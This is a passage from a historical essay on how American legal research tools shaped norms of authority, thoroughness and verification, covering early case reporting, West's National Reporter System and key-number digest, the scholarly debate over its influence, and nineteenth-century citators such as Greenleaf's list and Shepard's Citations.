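# How Research Tools Changed What Lawyers Treat as Authoritative, from Digests to AI Assistants

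## What legal authority is, and how lawyers found it before 1870

Legal research means finding the law that applies to a problem and making sure that it still applies. In common-law countries, which took their legal system from England, much of this work is searching for old court decisions, because judges decide new disputes by looking at how earlier judges decided similar ones. In the late nineteenth century, American lawyers began to make wide use of printed digests, which arrange points of law from many cases by subject, and citators, which list the later cases that mention an earlier one. Computers brought full-text search in the 1970s and ranked results in the 1990s, and since 2022 lawyers have had AI assistants that write an answer instead of returning a list. Each tool made searching faster, but it also had some effect on what lawyers would rely on, how long they thought they had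 to keep looking, and what they meant when they told a court that they had checked.

### Opinions that bind and opinions that persuade

When an appeals court decides a case, one of its judges usually writes an opinion, which sets out the facts, the result and the reasons. Later courts use the opinion as a precedent, which guides or controls how they decide similar cases. CALI's *Judicial Opinions & Common Law*, a textbook chapter on legal research, illustrates this with the warning that American police give to suspects. The Fifth Amendment protects accused people in a few broad phrases and doesn't mention a warning. The Supreme Court read the duty to warn into it in *Miranda v. Arizona*. Later courts had to decide when a suspect is in "custody" and what counts as "interrogation", so a lawyer could learn almost none of these rules from the Constitution alone.

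Precedents differ in force, and *Hart v. Massanari* (Kozinski, 2001) gives one of the clearest accounts of how. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered whether to discipline a lawyer for citing a decision that the court had marked as not for citation. Persuasive authority is anything that a court may follow if it finds the reasoning convincing, such as a decision from another state, a foreign judgment, a treatise, or a law review article. The court should acknowledge it but may decide otherwise. A court must follow binding authority even if it disagrees. A trial judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit even when sure that it got the law wrong, while a judge in Boston may read the same opinion and reject it.

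The first three-judge panel of a federal appeals court to publish an opinion on a question settles it for every later panel of that court, however badly the lawyers argued the point, until a larger panel or the Supreme Court overrules it or Congress changes the law. Federal trial court opinions bind no other court. Kozinski regarded most of these rules as policy that the courts could have set differently. But under these rules a binding opinion is more than information about the law, because, as he wrote, "caselaw on point is the law".

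Lawyers expect their research to turn up a text that settles a question simply because it exists. Berring (1994), in *Collapse of the Structure of the Legal Research Universe*, pointed out that a literature search in most of the humanities or social sciences finds prevailing views and disputes between camps, but no such text. Berring, a law librarian, found the lawyers' expectation odd, since legal theorists had known for a century that judges are fallible people, often political appointees who rely on recent graduates for help. Yet lawyers went on treating judicial opinions as primary sources. Berring suspected that this had less to do with theory than with how publishers printed and organized the cases.

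That suspicion has some historical support, because common-law lawyers did not always think this way. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, held that decisions do not make law "properly so-called", though they are strong evidence of what the law is. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* appeared between 1765 and 1769, reasoned that a judge may mistake the law, in which case the decision was not law. On this view, a judge's opinion was like a scientist's report of an experiment, one attempt to describe something that already existed. In 1805 the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected one of its own earlier decisions in the same way, declaring without explanation that it "was not law".

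Kozinski argued that strict binding precedent needed two things that arrived only in the nineteenth century: a clear ranking of courts, so that everyone knew whose decisions controlled, and reliable reporting, so that a later court could know exactly what an earlier one had decided. Massachusetts shows what happened without the reporting. *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993) recounts that the colony's laws of 1648 ordered courts to record every judgment with its reasons, for posterity to use as precedent. But nobody published the judgments, and lawyers went on relying on English books.

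Kozinski's history calls for some caution because he was using it to defend the Ninth Circuit's rule. The lawyer facing discipline had relied on *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), in which another federal appeals court had held that judges of the founding era regarded all decisions as binding, including ones that survived only in memory or in a lawyer's notes. To answer that, Kozinski needed to show that early judges had treated precedent more loosely. The historian William Holdsworth, whom Kozinski quotes, took a position in between. He wrote that courts generally had to follow decided cases, but that judges had so many accepted ways around the rule that they could largely choose when to obey it. An early exception was stricter. When all the judges of England met in the body known as the Exchequer Chamber to resolve a hard question, later courts treated the result as binding. The idea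 of precedent therefore existed before better books made it much harder for judges to escape one.

### Being bound by a source and believing it

Lawyers also trust sources that bind nobody. The library scholar Patrick Wilson called this kind of influence "cognitive authority" in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983). He started from the idea that people learn nearly everything beyond their own narrow experience from others, but do not believe everyone equally. Their cognitive authorities are the people they let influence them because those people seem to know what they are talking about. Cognitive authority therefore exists only where somebody grants it. The account of Wilson on Encyclopedia.pub distinguishes it from the authority that comes with a position in a hierarchy, which a court has whether or not anyone thinks its judges wise.

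A decision can have the highest legal authority and still be almost impossible for lawyers to find. On February 17, 1794, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Yale Todd*, a case about the scope of judicial power. The Court had no official reporter and nobody printed the case, so it was nearly useless as a precedent for the next 57 years. In 1851 the justices decided *United States v. Ferreira*, which raised a related question, and someone drew their attention to *Yale Todd* only after they had delivered their opinion. The Chief Justice then had a summary of *Yale Todd* added to the printed report of *Ferreira* so that the earlier case would not be overlooked again.

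Blackstone's *Commentaries*, by contrast, were a professor's guide to English law and did not bind American judges. Callister and Neacsu (2021), in *An Ecological and Holistic Analysis of the Epistemic Value of Law Libraries*, report that by 1790 the work had sold nearly as many copies in America as in England. A Philadelphia edition had appeared by 1772, and another followed in 1803 with notes on Virginia and federal law. Frontier lawyers learned their trade from the work. According to the historian Daniel Boorstin, the *Commentaries* were all the law there was for most American lawyers in the nation's first century.

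Callister and Neacsu extend Wilson's idea from people to libraries, which show readers what deserves trust by choosing and classifying books. The idea also applies to indexes and search engines. None of these can bind a court, but a lawyer who believes an index is complete will search no further, so binding cases missing from it may not reach the judge.

Three professional norms govern that lawyer's work. Authority determines which sources count and how much weight each carries. Thoroughness determines when a search has gone far enough to stop. Verification means checking that a source exists, supports the claim made for it, and is still good law, meaning that no later court or statute has undone it. Lawyers had some version of all three norms long before they had real research tools, though those versions would look strange now.

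### Memory, notes and unreliable books

Medieval English courts recorded their cases on parchment rolls, but the rolls left out the facts and the reasons. Lawyers rarely mentioned earlier cases, and when they did, they relied on memory or on notes they had taken in the courtroom. Around 1250 Henry de Bracton worked through the rolls, copied out about two thousand cases and based a treatise on them, but few others could do the same. Manuscript reports, where they existed, had different page numbers in each copy, so lawyers cited a case by year and court term, and a reader had to go through all of that term's cases to find it. Ogden quotes a legal historian who describes argument in this period as full of phrases like "I have seen" and "I remember". The speaker could only hope that the judge had also sat in the earlier case and would remember it.

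Printing reached England in 1476 and made cases much easier to find, but it did less to make the reports accurate. English judges did not generally write their opinions down, so the printed reports came from lawyers and students who took notes in court and sold the result. Several might attend the same hearing and publish different accounts of it. Kozinski cites one case, *Clerk v. Day*, that appeared in four books, all of which got it wrong, including its name. Other reports came from second-hand notes found among a dead man's papers. Edward Coke, the most admired of the reporters, published *Heydon's Case* in 1602, eighteen years after the decision, and had a habit of changing what judges had said to match what he thought they should have said. John Campbell, a later reporter, left out decisions he thought unsound, and used to boast that he had a drawer with enough of one chief justice's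 bad decisions to fill another volume.

A judge could refuse to believe a private reporter's account of a case. English judges contradicted reports by citing a better one or their own clear recollection of the case, and sometimes rejected a report entirely for error. Lord Mansfield, the leading English judge of the later eighteenth century, was suspiciously quick to find fault with reports of cases he disliked. Judges could abuse this power, but it was necessary because somebody had to choose between conflicting versions. Nineteenth-century scholars wrote books ranking the reporters by trustworthiness, and a lawyer citing a case had to know who had reported it, because the decision's legal authority rested on the cognitive authority of a private note-taker.

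American lawyers began with even less. In his *Memoirs*, James Kent described joining New York's highest common-law court in 1798 and finding no reports or state precedents, only opinions that judges delivered aloud. "We had no law of our own, and nobody knew what it was," he recalled. The New York Courts' *History of Law Reporting* credits Kent with pressing his fellow judges to write down their decisions, and the state had an official reporter by 1804. Kent was describing his own achievements in old age, but others had the same complaint. Ephraim Kirby, who published a volume of Connecticut cases in 1789, explained that people soon forgot or misremembered what the courts had decided. Alexander Dallas started reporting United States Supreme Court cases at about the same time, with poor materials. No formal manuscript opinion is known to survive from that court's first decade, and Dallas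 cannot have attended every session.

### What the norms asked of a lawyer

There were so few law books that being thorough could mean reading all of them. In 1769 John Rutledge of South Carolina, later Chief Justice of the United States, advised a younger brother studying law in London to read Coke over and over until he had mastered it, to read the statutes from end to end, and to read every case reported in the eighty-one years since the revolution of 1688. He also told him to copy out whatever was useful. Callister and Neacsu reprint the advice. Copying mattered because a lawyer's notebook was then the main tool for finding law. The other was the printed abridgment, a collection of short case summaries. Berring describes abridgments as little more than lists, often in no discernible order.

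Berring's example of the type is Daniel Webster, the lawyer and senator, who "probably read every case" that American appellate courts published, and probably the English ones as well, and kept them in order by memory. The figures in Ogden make this believable for the start of Webster's career. In 1810 there were eighteen published volumes of American reports. By about 1822 a reviewer counted 140, plus 400 English and Irish ones. Reading them all at a volume a week would take more than ten years, and the number was growing. Rutledge and Webster were exceptional lawyers, and a letter of advice records an ideal. How much an ordinary country lawyer read is unknown. Still, a lawyer who met the ideal knew that he had missed nothing in print, a certainty that no later standard of thoroughness would provide.

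Lawyers were less strict about what counted as authority. In the early nineteenth century, American lawyers cited English reports more often than American ones, despite the recent war, because there were more of them. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, describes how Kent overcame his colleagues' reluctance to follow English law by showing that French and civil law led to the same result. Hulsebosch (2009), in *Empire of Law*, traces how Kent's imported law books shaped his own reports and the four volumes of his *Commentaries on American Law* (1826–1830), which lawyers could get anywhere in the Union. The *Commentaries* combine older and newer ideas of authority. Kent called court decisions the "best evidence" of the common law, as Hale might have done, and then explained that decided cases become precedents.

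Scarcity does not account for all of this looseness, because judges with access to the same books could differ widely about what support an opinion needed. John Marshall, Chief Justice from 1801 to 1835, argued from principle and cited only one earlier decision across four of his most important opinions, though he had plenty to choose from. Joseph Story, who sat on the same court, filled his opinions with citations, and in an anecdote lawyers told, Marshall would announce a result and add that Story would furnish the authorities.

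Verification was the weakest of the three. A careful lawyer could check whether a case was real and accurately reported by comparing rival reports and asking who had written them. It was harder to find out whether the case was still good law, because nothing in the volume that reported it pointed to later decisions. Simon Greenleaf, who in 1807 was the only lawyer in Gray, Maine, once rested an argument on an English decision that seemed to settle the matter, and the judges told him that it had been overruled and had no authority. He later published a table of overruled cases. Unless a lawyer had read and remembered all the reports, he would learn that a case had been overruled only if a judge or an opponent happened to recall the later decision in court.

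Written argument began to change this before the great publishing projects did. In 1849 the Supreme Court cut oral argument to two hours and refused to hear lawyers who had not first filed a printed abstract listing the authorities they meant to cite, and they could refer to no others. Ogden points out that American judges, unlike English ones, could now study a lawyer's cases before the hearing and again while writing the decision. Lawyers who had not checked how later courts had treated those cases ran a growing risk that the judges would check for themselves.

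## West's reporters and digests from the 1870s: every case published, every point classified

Daniel Webster had probably read every reported case, and a lawyer who had done that needed no index. By the 1870s there were too many for anyone to read them all. Mart, in *Teaching the Benefits and Limits of Human Classification and Machine Algorithms*, estimated from three sample volumes that the 536 volumes of American reports in existence in 1839 could have held about 68,000 cases. In 1882 J. L. High published an article titled "What Shall Be Done with the Reports?" Berring points out that the output lawyers of the period complained about was modest by modern standards. He thinks they were losing a whole way of working, which relied on memory and private notes. West, a salesman, created the system that replaced it.

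### Why West printed everything

In October 1876, John B. West, who was neither a lawyer nor a librarian, started *The Syllabi*, a small paper that carried recent court decisions, in St. Paul, Minnesota. According to the ABA Journal's *John B. West brings case law to lawyers with the Syllabi*, West and his brother later took on two outside partners, used the capital to buy up competitors, and began to print nearly every decision from the courts they covered. This became the National Reporter System, a set of regional series that each reported the courts of several states in one standard, cheap format.

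Earlier reporters had mostly chosen their cases, or had relied on respected lawyers to choose. Berring calls West's decision to publish every case a marketing choice. A publisher who prints everything doesn't need to pay experts to select cases, and can promise customers that no opponent will cite a case missing from their set. This explanation is a reconstruction, though, since Berring knew of only one recorded statement of West's philosophy, in an 1889 exchange among law publishers. The company's advertising at least fits the commercial explanation. Davies (2011), in *West's Words, Ho! Law Books by the Million, Plus a Few*, reprinted a 1901 promotional pamphlet in which the firm called itself the largest law-book house in the world.

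West's decision to publish every case changed what lawyers could cite. John Campbell had left out decisions he thought unsound, but West printed weak and strong opinions alike and left lawyers and judges to sort them out. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, complained in 1924, "Increase of numbers has not made for increase of respect." He thought citing precedent was beginning to count for less and appealing to principle for more. Seventy years later, Berring saw little sign of this change, as lawyers were still citing strings of cases and had far more cases to cite.

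West's reporters have never included every case that judges decided. They contain mostly appellate opinions, and appeals courts don't release all of theirs for publication. *Using the West Key Number System as a Data Collection* (Silverstein, 2016) reports that the intermediate appeals courts of Illinois resolved 2,248 cases on the merits in 2013, 531 of them by a published opinion. In criminal matters, the figure was 314 out of 2,386. Very few state trial court decisions are published. The Illinois figures are recent and may not describe the nineteenth century well.

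### From an opinion to a key number

Suppose a warehouse worker breaks her arm on the job, and her manager threatens to fire her husband unless she signs away all her claims against the company. She signs, and a year later she asks a lawyer whether the agreement binds her. The reports may contain an opinion about a similar threat. To find it, her lawyer depends on work that West's staff did when the opinion came out.

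Silverstein describes how they do that work today. A lawyer employed by West reads the opinion and writes a headnote for each distinct point of law in it. A case like the worker's might produce one headnote on the threat and another on what evidence the jury could hear. The lawyer may borrow the judge's words or, as Mart notes, summarize them. Another lawyer, called a classifier, gives each headnote one or more key numbers, which more senior colleagues check. The average classifier has worked at West for over twenty years. In a typical year the staff write 450,000 headnotes and make more than 550,000 classifications, an average of eight per opinion.

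West classifies the headnote on the threat under 331k18. Topic 331 is Release, the law on agreements to give up a claim, and 18 is the key number for duress in that topic's outline. West groups its more than 400 topics into seven divisions: Persons, Property, Contracts, Torts, Crimes, Remedies and Government. The topics contain over 100,000 key numbers, because the company wanted one for every legal situation that could come up in a case.

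West bought the rights to the best subject classification then available, had experts revise it, and began publishing the digest in 1887. The Century Edition then collected points of law from all reported American cases up to 1896, in fifty volumes, under a single alphabetical list of subjects. West introduced the key numbers in 1908.

The worker's lawyer can find 331k18 in three ways. The Descriptive Word Index, an alphabetical list of facts and legal terms, leads from an everyday word to a topic and number. A lawyer who already thinks of the problem as one about releases can go to that topic and scan its outline for "Duress". A lawyer who knows one relevant case can open it in the reporter, find the right headnote and copy the number.

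The lawyer then works through the Decennial Digests, which each gather about ten years of headnotes, and the General Digest for the latest cases, reading the entries under Release 18 in each. The Century Edition covers the oldest cases, but West compiled it before it had key numbers, so the lawyer has to find the matching subject there. A ruling by the state's own supreme court would bind the trial judge. If there is none, a case from Ohio in 1911 and another from Oregon in 1954 would appear under the same number, and either might persuade the judge. The lawyer still has to read the opinions, because a headnote is an editor's summary with no legal force, and then check their later history in a citator such as Shepard's Citations. Simon Greenleaf, alone with his books in Maine in 1807, could not have made this search.

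### One arrangement for every user

Librarians call a tool like West's digest a pre-coordinated index. The designer sets the headings and their order before anyone searches it, and one arrangement has to serve every user.

Berring explained the idea with his son's baseball cards. The manufacturer numbers each card, which gives it one place in the stack, and supplies a checklist for looking up a player's number. Berring thought this perfectly rational, but his son disagreed because finding a card took two steps and the numbers meant nothing to him. He preferred to sort the cards by team, position, birth date or, as he eventually proposed, how ugly the player was. But a stack can be in only one order at a time, and the manufacturer had chosen one that any buyer who could count could use.

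Printed digests had the same limitation. An editor could put a headnote under two key numbers, but the volumes came in one order. Anyone else was free to summarize the same cases and arrange them differently, and some publishers did for particular states or courts, but nobody could afford to match West across the whole country. West's single scheme also had to fit states with quite different laws. Berring called it "marvelously crazy" to use one subject arrangement for California, Delaware and New York, and could explain its success only by the power of the system behind it.

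Lawyers had good practical reasons to use West's digest, because an index brings together cases on the same idea even when the judges put it in different words. Mart reports a study by the legal publisher BNA in which law students answered half of the research questions with indexes and the other half by searching the text. They succeeded 86 percent of the time with indexes and 23 percent with text searches. BNA was testing indexes to one of its own publications, so the size of the gap should be treated with caution, and the study did not involve West's digest. Still, the result helps explain why a sensible lawyer might trust a professional indexer.

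### How the index came to look like the law

Some historians have thought that finding tools can change how people understand the law, in addition to earning their trust. *De Vries on Legal Research and Reasoning in a Digital Medium* (2018) quotes Theodore Plucknett's argument, from his history of the common law, that the books lawyers worked with left "a permanent mark upon the finished product". Berring made a much more specific claim about West.

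Berring's argument begins at Harvard Law School, where Christopher Columbus Langdell became dean in 1870. Under Langdell's case method, students read appellate opinions and worked out the principles for themselves, and he thought of the library as their laboratory. His courses divided the law much as West's digest later did. Berring compared the digest's seven divisions with the first-year courses at Berkeley, where he taught. Property, Contracts and Torts appear in both lists, and Crimes corresponds to Criminal Law. Remedies came up in several of the courses, and Government in Civil Procedure and Constitutional Law, so only Persons had no obvious counterpart.

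A law student learned the categories in class and saw them again in the library. Some of those students became judges and wrote opinions in the same terms, and West's editors filed those opinions under the same headings. Berring argued that after a few generations lawyers forgot that anyone had chosen the categories and assumed the law was naturally divided that way.

Berring (2000), in *Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts*, traced the scheme to Blackstone, whose lectures had organized a jumble of English custom and practice into orderly subjects. Drawing on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of medical classifications, he explained that the better a classification works, the less its users notice it. Someone may have made a choice just for convenience, but people who learn the system later don't see that there was a choice. Berring thought that lawyers trained this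 way lived in a "universe of thinkable thoughts", a phrase he had first heard from Daniel Dabney, a specialist in library and information science.

This would also have changed what counted as a thorough search. West advertised the Century Edition as a digest of all the points of law in all reported American cases, and as the only enterprise that attempted to cover them. If every point a judge could decide had its place in the scheme, a lawyer who had read everything under the right number had read everything on the question. John Rutledge had told his brother to read all the cases, but a digest user could read only those on one point and stop with nearly the same confidence. That confidence depended on granting what Patrick Wilson calls cognitive authority to an indexer the lawyer had never met. If West's editor had filed the Ohio case under a heading about contracts in general, the worker's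 lawyer would have had no way of knowing that it was missing.

It is hard to say how many lawyers stopped there. Berring reasoned from the digest's design and the way law schools taught, not from records of lawyers at work, and he admitted that nobody had "been able to get much of a handle" on how lawyers do research. The resemblance between the courses and the digest proves less than it seems to, because it could come from Blackstone's scheme, from which Berring himself says both descended. The Langdell half of the story is also disputed. The historian Bruce Kimball points to inconsistencies in the traditional account of Langdell and notes that recent scholarship has challenged it.

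### Did the categories hold back new ideas?

New ideas are at a disadvantage if lawyers can only look for ideas that already have a heading. In *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?*, first published in 1989, Stefancic and Delgado (2012) argued that indexes make a lawyer's work easier but confine it to "predetermined channels", so that reform becomes difficult even to imagine. Wheeler (2021), in *An Introduction to "Critical Legal Research"*, explains that they meant the Library of Congress subject headings, the Index to Legal Periodicals and West's digest. They called the problem the "triple helix dilemma", a name that suggests DNA, because they thought the indexes copied existing ideas from one generation to the next.

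A lawyer whose client has an unusual grievance might look for a heading, find only the established ones, and recast the problem to fit. The judge would then answer the question as the lawyer framed it, and West's editor would file the answer under the heading the lawyer had chosen. Berring gave civil rights law and feminist legal theory as examples of new fields that West's editors broke up and distributed among old categories.

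The categories did change. Criminal Law Library Blog's *West Announces Changes to the Topic and Key Number System* describes one revision in which editors reclassified over 300,000 headnotes and created a topic called Protection of Endangered Persons, which includes restraining orders and other protection from domestic violence, harassment and stalking. Both sides could use this example, because West made room for a new subject, but courts had been deciding such cases before the topic existed, and their headnotes had been filed under other topics.

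In a 1909 piece quoted in Custer (2010), *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts Versus the Facts of Empirical Research*, John West himself called a rigid permanent classification impossible. He wrote that lawyers no longer needed a title on Piracy, and that their forefathers had managed without titles on Street Railways or Electricity. According to Silverstein, the company now makes hundreds or even thousands of changes to the key numbers every year. Nobody in this dispute measures how long a new kind of claim had to wait between its first appearance in the courts and its first heading, so a reader can't tell whether the digest held ideas back for decades or for a year or two.

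Delgado and Stefancic returned to the subject in 2007 and concluded that computer searching had many of the same faults as the printed indexes. This complicates their original argument, because if lawyers kept thinking along the same lines once they could search for any word, the index may never have been what limited them. Perhaps judges still wrote in the old categories, so that even an unrestricted search returned the old ideas. But then the habit would lie in the profession, and the index would be at most one cause among several. Their own remedy didn't depend on a better index either. Krishnaswami (2021), in *Using Principles of Critical Information Theory to Teach Progressive Approaches*, quotes them as saying that reform takes "a conceptual advance that sees old material in a new light".

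### Dabney's defence

Dabney defended the key numbers at a 2006 conference on Berring's work, and his essay appears in the resulting book, *Legal information and the development of American law* (Danner and Houdek, 2008). He was not a neutral party, since by 2000 he was working in research and development at West, and the book carries the company's imprint.

His defence rests on literary warrant, the principle that indexers create a heading only when its subject has appeared in the literature they are indexing, not because the subject might or ought to exist. For West's classifiers, that literature is judges' opinions. If the key numbers look conservative, Dabney argued, it is because case law is built on precedent and always looks backward, which would mean that Delgado and Stefancic were blaming the index for a feature of the law.

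Yet Dabney also wrote that an idea without a place in the system "becomes an unthinkable thought", and that leaving an idea out could be an obstacle to considering it. Custer, a law librarian, saw a contradiction here. He argued that if the headings simply follow the cases, every idea in the cases should have a heading, so the system can't make any of them unthinkable. But both statements can be true if the headings lag behind the cases. Editors may take their headings from one generation of cases and use them to sort the next, until enough cases don't fit to justify a change. Literary warrant would then explain where the categories came from without ruling out that they had effects afterwards.

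Dabney gave the example of a man who buys a dog, later discovers that it has mange and wants his money back. A trained lawyer, Dabney said, sees this as a question of sales law, and in particular of the implied warranty that goods are fit to sell. The lawyer therefore looks for warranties under Sales in the digest. "Dog law" was not a category for such a lawyer, and Dabney suggested that it became possible only when computers let lawyers search for the word "dog".

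When Custer tried it, he first thought of "dogs", and the Descriptive Word Index soon led him to a key number under Animals, with some relevant cases. He then found a 1927 annotation on the constitutionality of "dog laws", books on the law of dogs from as early as the 1870s, and more than eighty pre-1980 law review articles that used the phrase "dog law". One example on a small subject can't settle a general question, but it counts against the strong version of the claim, because lawyers had been thinking and writing about dog law for a century under a classification that supposedly gave it no place.

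### The Kansas survey

Custer also conducted a survey, the most direct test of Dabney's view in *Law Library Journal*. He took his hypotheses from Peter Schanck, who had argued in 1990 that key numbers and headnotes had little or no effect on the law or on how lawyers understood it. Schanck reasoned that lawyers use several research tools and that some never open a digest. Those who do, he argued, tend to search for facts more than doctrines, and by the time they read the cases, they have forgotten the headings that led to them.

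Custer mailed his questions to 526 lawyers in Douglas County, Kansas, including the law faculty of the state university. He got 121 replies, a response rate of 23 percent, with 31 of them from the faculty. The main results were these:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you use West digests, in print or online? | 56 of 121 did, 17 of them frequently |
| Do you start from the word index or the topic outline? | Of 56 digest users, 20 preferred the index, 5 the outline, and 31 used both |
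| Do you scan all or most of the cases under several key numbers? | Of 56 digest users, 38 did and 13 did not |
| Do you think first of first-year courses when you think of areas of law? | 41 of 99 did |
| How do you search for cases on Westlaw, West's online service? | 52 of 91 searched for words, 25 used the digest, and 14 used another method |

All but three of the respondents used more than one research tool. Custer concluded that Schanck was right and Dabney wrong. In his view, the key numbers and the law did not influence each other, and the digest was a "minor player".

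That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. Digests, with 56 users, were the third most common tool on Custer's list, behind annotated statutes with 89 and law reviews with 82. It is also odd to treat 41 percent as a low share of lawyers whose first thought about the law is the name of a first-year course, when some of them had left law school decades before. And a lawyer who reads every case under several key numbers may well ignore the headings, as Schanck said, but West's classifiers have still decided which cases that lawyer reads.

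Timing is a bigger problem, because Berring claimed that the digest shaped legal thought for about a century before computers, while Custer surveyed lawyers in about 2009, when 100 of his 121 respondents searched online. Lawyers can stop using a tool after its categories have become part of law courses and judicial opinions. A questionnaire also can't easily detect an influence that, on Berring's theory, people don't notice. One respondent did claim to notice it, writing that "the digest stands in for our thoughts", but other comments were less reverent, including one that "West was great for the nineteenth and early twentieth century."

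The survey does not test literary warrant, which would require comparing the headings with the opinions over time to see which came first. Custer acknowledged other weaknesses. He had not asked what kind of research respondents were doing, some may have misunderstood his terms, and some may have used the digest online without knowing it, by clicking a link in a headnote. His results are decent evidence that the digest no longer dominated research in one university county, but weak evidence about anything earlier.

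### How much influence the digest really had

Danner (2016) found that English journals were complaining in the late 1820s about "case-lawyers", who hunted for a precedent that matched their facts and cared little for the principles behind it. American periodicals later took up the complaint. The habit that Berring associates with the digest therefore existed half a century before *The Syllabi*, though West may have made it easier and more rewarding.

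The categories were also more visible than Berring suggests, at least to people who wrote about them. Danner (2017) describes efforts in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to arrange American law better, in a work that supporters hoped would rank with the *Commentaries* of Blackstone and Kent. In 1935 another critic, Charles Ulrich, wrote that digests owed their headings mainly to "historical accident, intuition, or editorial caprice". These scholars had a special interest in classification and knew that somebody had chosen the categories, though a busy practitioner may never have thought about it.

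Better evidence that people came to treat West's categories as facts about the law comes from researchers who used them as data. Silverstein collected many such studies. Fritz Snyder counted how often each digest topic appeared in decisions of the Montana Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit between 1945 and 1997, and offered the totals as a guide to which areas of law were most litigated and perhaps most important. To measure how often federal appeals judges refused to read a statute in a way that produced absurd results, Frank Cross counted the opinions that West's editors had filed under the relevant key number. The count rose from fewer than five a year to about twenty. West later reorganized the topic and split that key number into several. A count like Cross's can therefore change because judges decide cases differently or because editors classify them differently, and the key number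 alone is not enough to tell which.

The digest's practical influence is well supported. West put the country's reported cases into one scheme, lawyers used it to find authority for most of the twentieth century, and an editor's choice of heading affected which cases they were likely to see. Its influence on legal thought is still mostly inferred from resemblances between the digest and the curriculum and between old headings and new opinions. The inference is plausible, and Custer's survey doesn't refute it. But a convincing demonstration would need at least one point of law on which West's editors drew a distinction first and judges began to follow it after reading the headnotes. Neither Berring nor the critics who built on his idea argued from such an example.

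## Citators from 1821 to the 1950s: checking whether a case is still good law

A lawyer who found a promising case in West's digest still couldn't tell whether a later court had overruled it. Simon Greenleaf had once relied on an overruled case in a Maine courtroom. A colleague recalled in a memorial address that Greenleaf decided at once to find out which other cases had lost their force and tell the profession. His 1821 book was an early citator, though Ogden found no use of that word before 1901.

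### Greenleaf's list and Story's letters

Careful lawyers of Greenleaf's time did this work themselves. David Hoffman, who wrote a popular guide to legal study, advised students to keep a "Note Book of Remarkable Cases Modified, Doubted, or Denied". Samuel Warren's English guide of 1835 told young lawyers to read each new volume of reports and write a note in the margin beside every older case it affected, a practice known as noting up. Noting up worked only for someone who read everything, as Daniel Webster had.

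Greenleaf's *A Collection of Cases Overruled, Doubted, or Limited in Their Application* saved other lawyers some of that reading. The first edition listed about 600 cases in alphabetical order, with what later judges had said about them. One entry, quoted in a Gallagher Law Library post on the book, records that a Justice Spencer had called a case "very unintelligible and illy reported". Greenleaf knew the list was incomplete and had blank pages bound in for additions. The third edition, in 1840, listed 3,000 cases. Reviewers complained mainly that he didn't always say which point in a case the later court had rejected.

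Joseph Story, the Supreme Court justice assigned to Maine's federal circuit, gave Greenleaf his own list of overruled cases. In August 1818 he had already suggested to Henry Wheaton, the Court's reporter, that a planned digest of its decisions include a table of weakened cases, marked D for doubted, O for overruled and so on, but the digest came out without one. Story warned Greenleaf that the job was difficult because a later court might weaken a case without overruling it, reject only one point in it, or mix its doubts so thoroughly with other remarks that nobody could separate them.

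Story praised Greenleaf's list for teaching lawyers to reason from principle and "to pass beyond the narrow boundary of authority". A lawyer who saw hundreds of discredited decisions in one book could hardly go on believing that a case was right because a court had decided it. The *North American Review* hoped Greenleaf's examples would encourage courts to revise their decisions "without reluctance". In 1857 a New York court considering whether to overrule an earlier decision cited the book as evidence that many courts had put principle ahead of precedent.

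Ogden calls Greenleaf the first person to compile a legal citation index. *Origins of bibliometrics, citation indexing, and citation analysis* (Shapiro, 1992) traces the idea back to the "tables of cases cited" that appeared in law books by 1743. A table of citations shows where a later book mentions a case. Greenleaf's index was more useful for verification because it also reported what later judges thought of the case, which he had needed to know in court.

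### How a plain list outlasted better ones

Samuel Linn, who published an index for Pennsylvania in 1857, explained that the citations in an opinion let a lawyer trace a principle only backwards, because no judge can cite a case that doesn't exist yet. Linn therefore listed the later cases under each earlier one, down to the page, and used asterisks to separate citations by lawyers from citations by judges. A second part quoted what the court had said when it questioned or overruled a case. In 1873 Melville Bigelow published an index of 20,000 cases, for which he claimed to have examined every volume of American and English reports. Robert Desty's *Federal Citations* of 1878 covered 27,000 cases and gave a phrase for the point of law. It also used one of thirteen letters to show how the later court had treated the earlier case, a kind of notation Story had proposed sixty years before.

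Frank Shepard's product looked poor beside these. Shepard, a salesman in Chicago, printed columns of numbers on gummed paper, which the buyer cut up and stuck in the margins of the reports. The numbers gave the volume and page of each later case that cited the one on that page, with no indication of what the later court had said, so a lawyer had to look up every case. Shepard had mechanized noting up, and his company promised in its directions that "any office boy" could do the pasting. Some lawyers still found the pasting too tedious and stuck the whole sheet inside the cover.

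Historians disagree about when Shepard began publishing citations. The usual date, 1873, came from the company, and *The Complex Relationship between Citations and Citators* (2015) repeats it. Ogden prefers 1875, because in September of that year the *Chicago Legal News* announced that Shepard was taking charge of a new branch office after four years with the bookseller E. B. Myers. Klemp-Skirvin reports both dates in *Shepardizing citation research* without choosing between them. The notice doesn't rule out that Shepard had already been publishing citations as a sideline, and Ogden could not find a copy of the first Illinois set. If 1875 is right, Shepard started a year after his employer published a rival index of Illinois cases by George Wendling, which was also a bare list.

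The strongest challenge came from A. C. King and H. B. Leonard, two lawyers in the small town of Dublin, Texas. From 1892 they published citators that used letters to show how a later court had treated a case and small raised numbers to show which point it had cited. In 1894 West's trade paper praised their books and complained that "annotation pasters" wasted lawyers' time on irrelevant cases. West had a commercial interest in this praise, since later that year it announced that it would sell King and Leonard's citators for its own reporters. Several volumes appeared in 1895, but there is no record of the project after that.

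Ogden attributes Shepard's success to his being a businessman. The others mostly published a book and moved on, while Shepard sold supplements and set out to cover every state in one format. The supplements would have mattered a lot, because the decision that ruins a lawyer's argument may be only a month old, and a current list of numbers will include it when a detailed index from ten years ago won't. Still, nobody knows why King and Leonard failed. Shepard's annotations may not have seemed a sure success at the time, as his 1889 advertisement offered gold-leaf labels and steel engravings of eminent lawyers but didn't mention the annotations.

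Shepard died in 1900, and his company moved to New York and replaced its gummed paper with bound volumes. By 1903 it had also adopted the features that had made its rivals better. Reviewers that year noted small numbers identifying the point of law cited and letters showing whether a later court had affirmed, criticized, distinguished, explained, followed, harmonized, limited, modified or overruled the case. Competitors lasted well into the twentieth century, but Shepard's eventually took over the market.

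### Reading an entry

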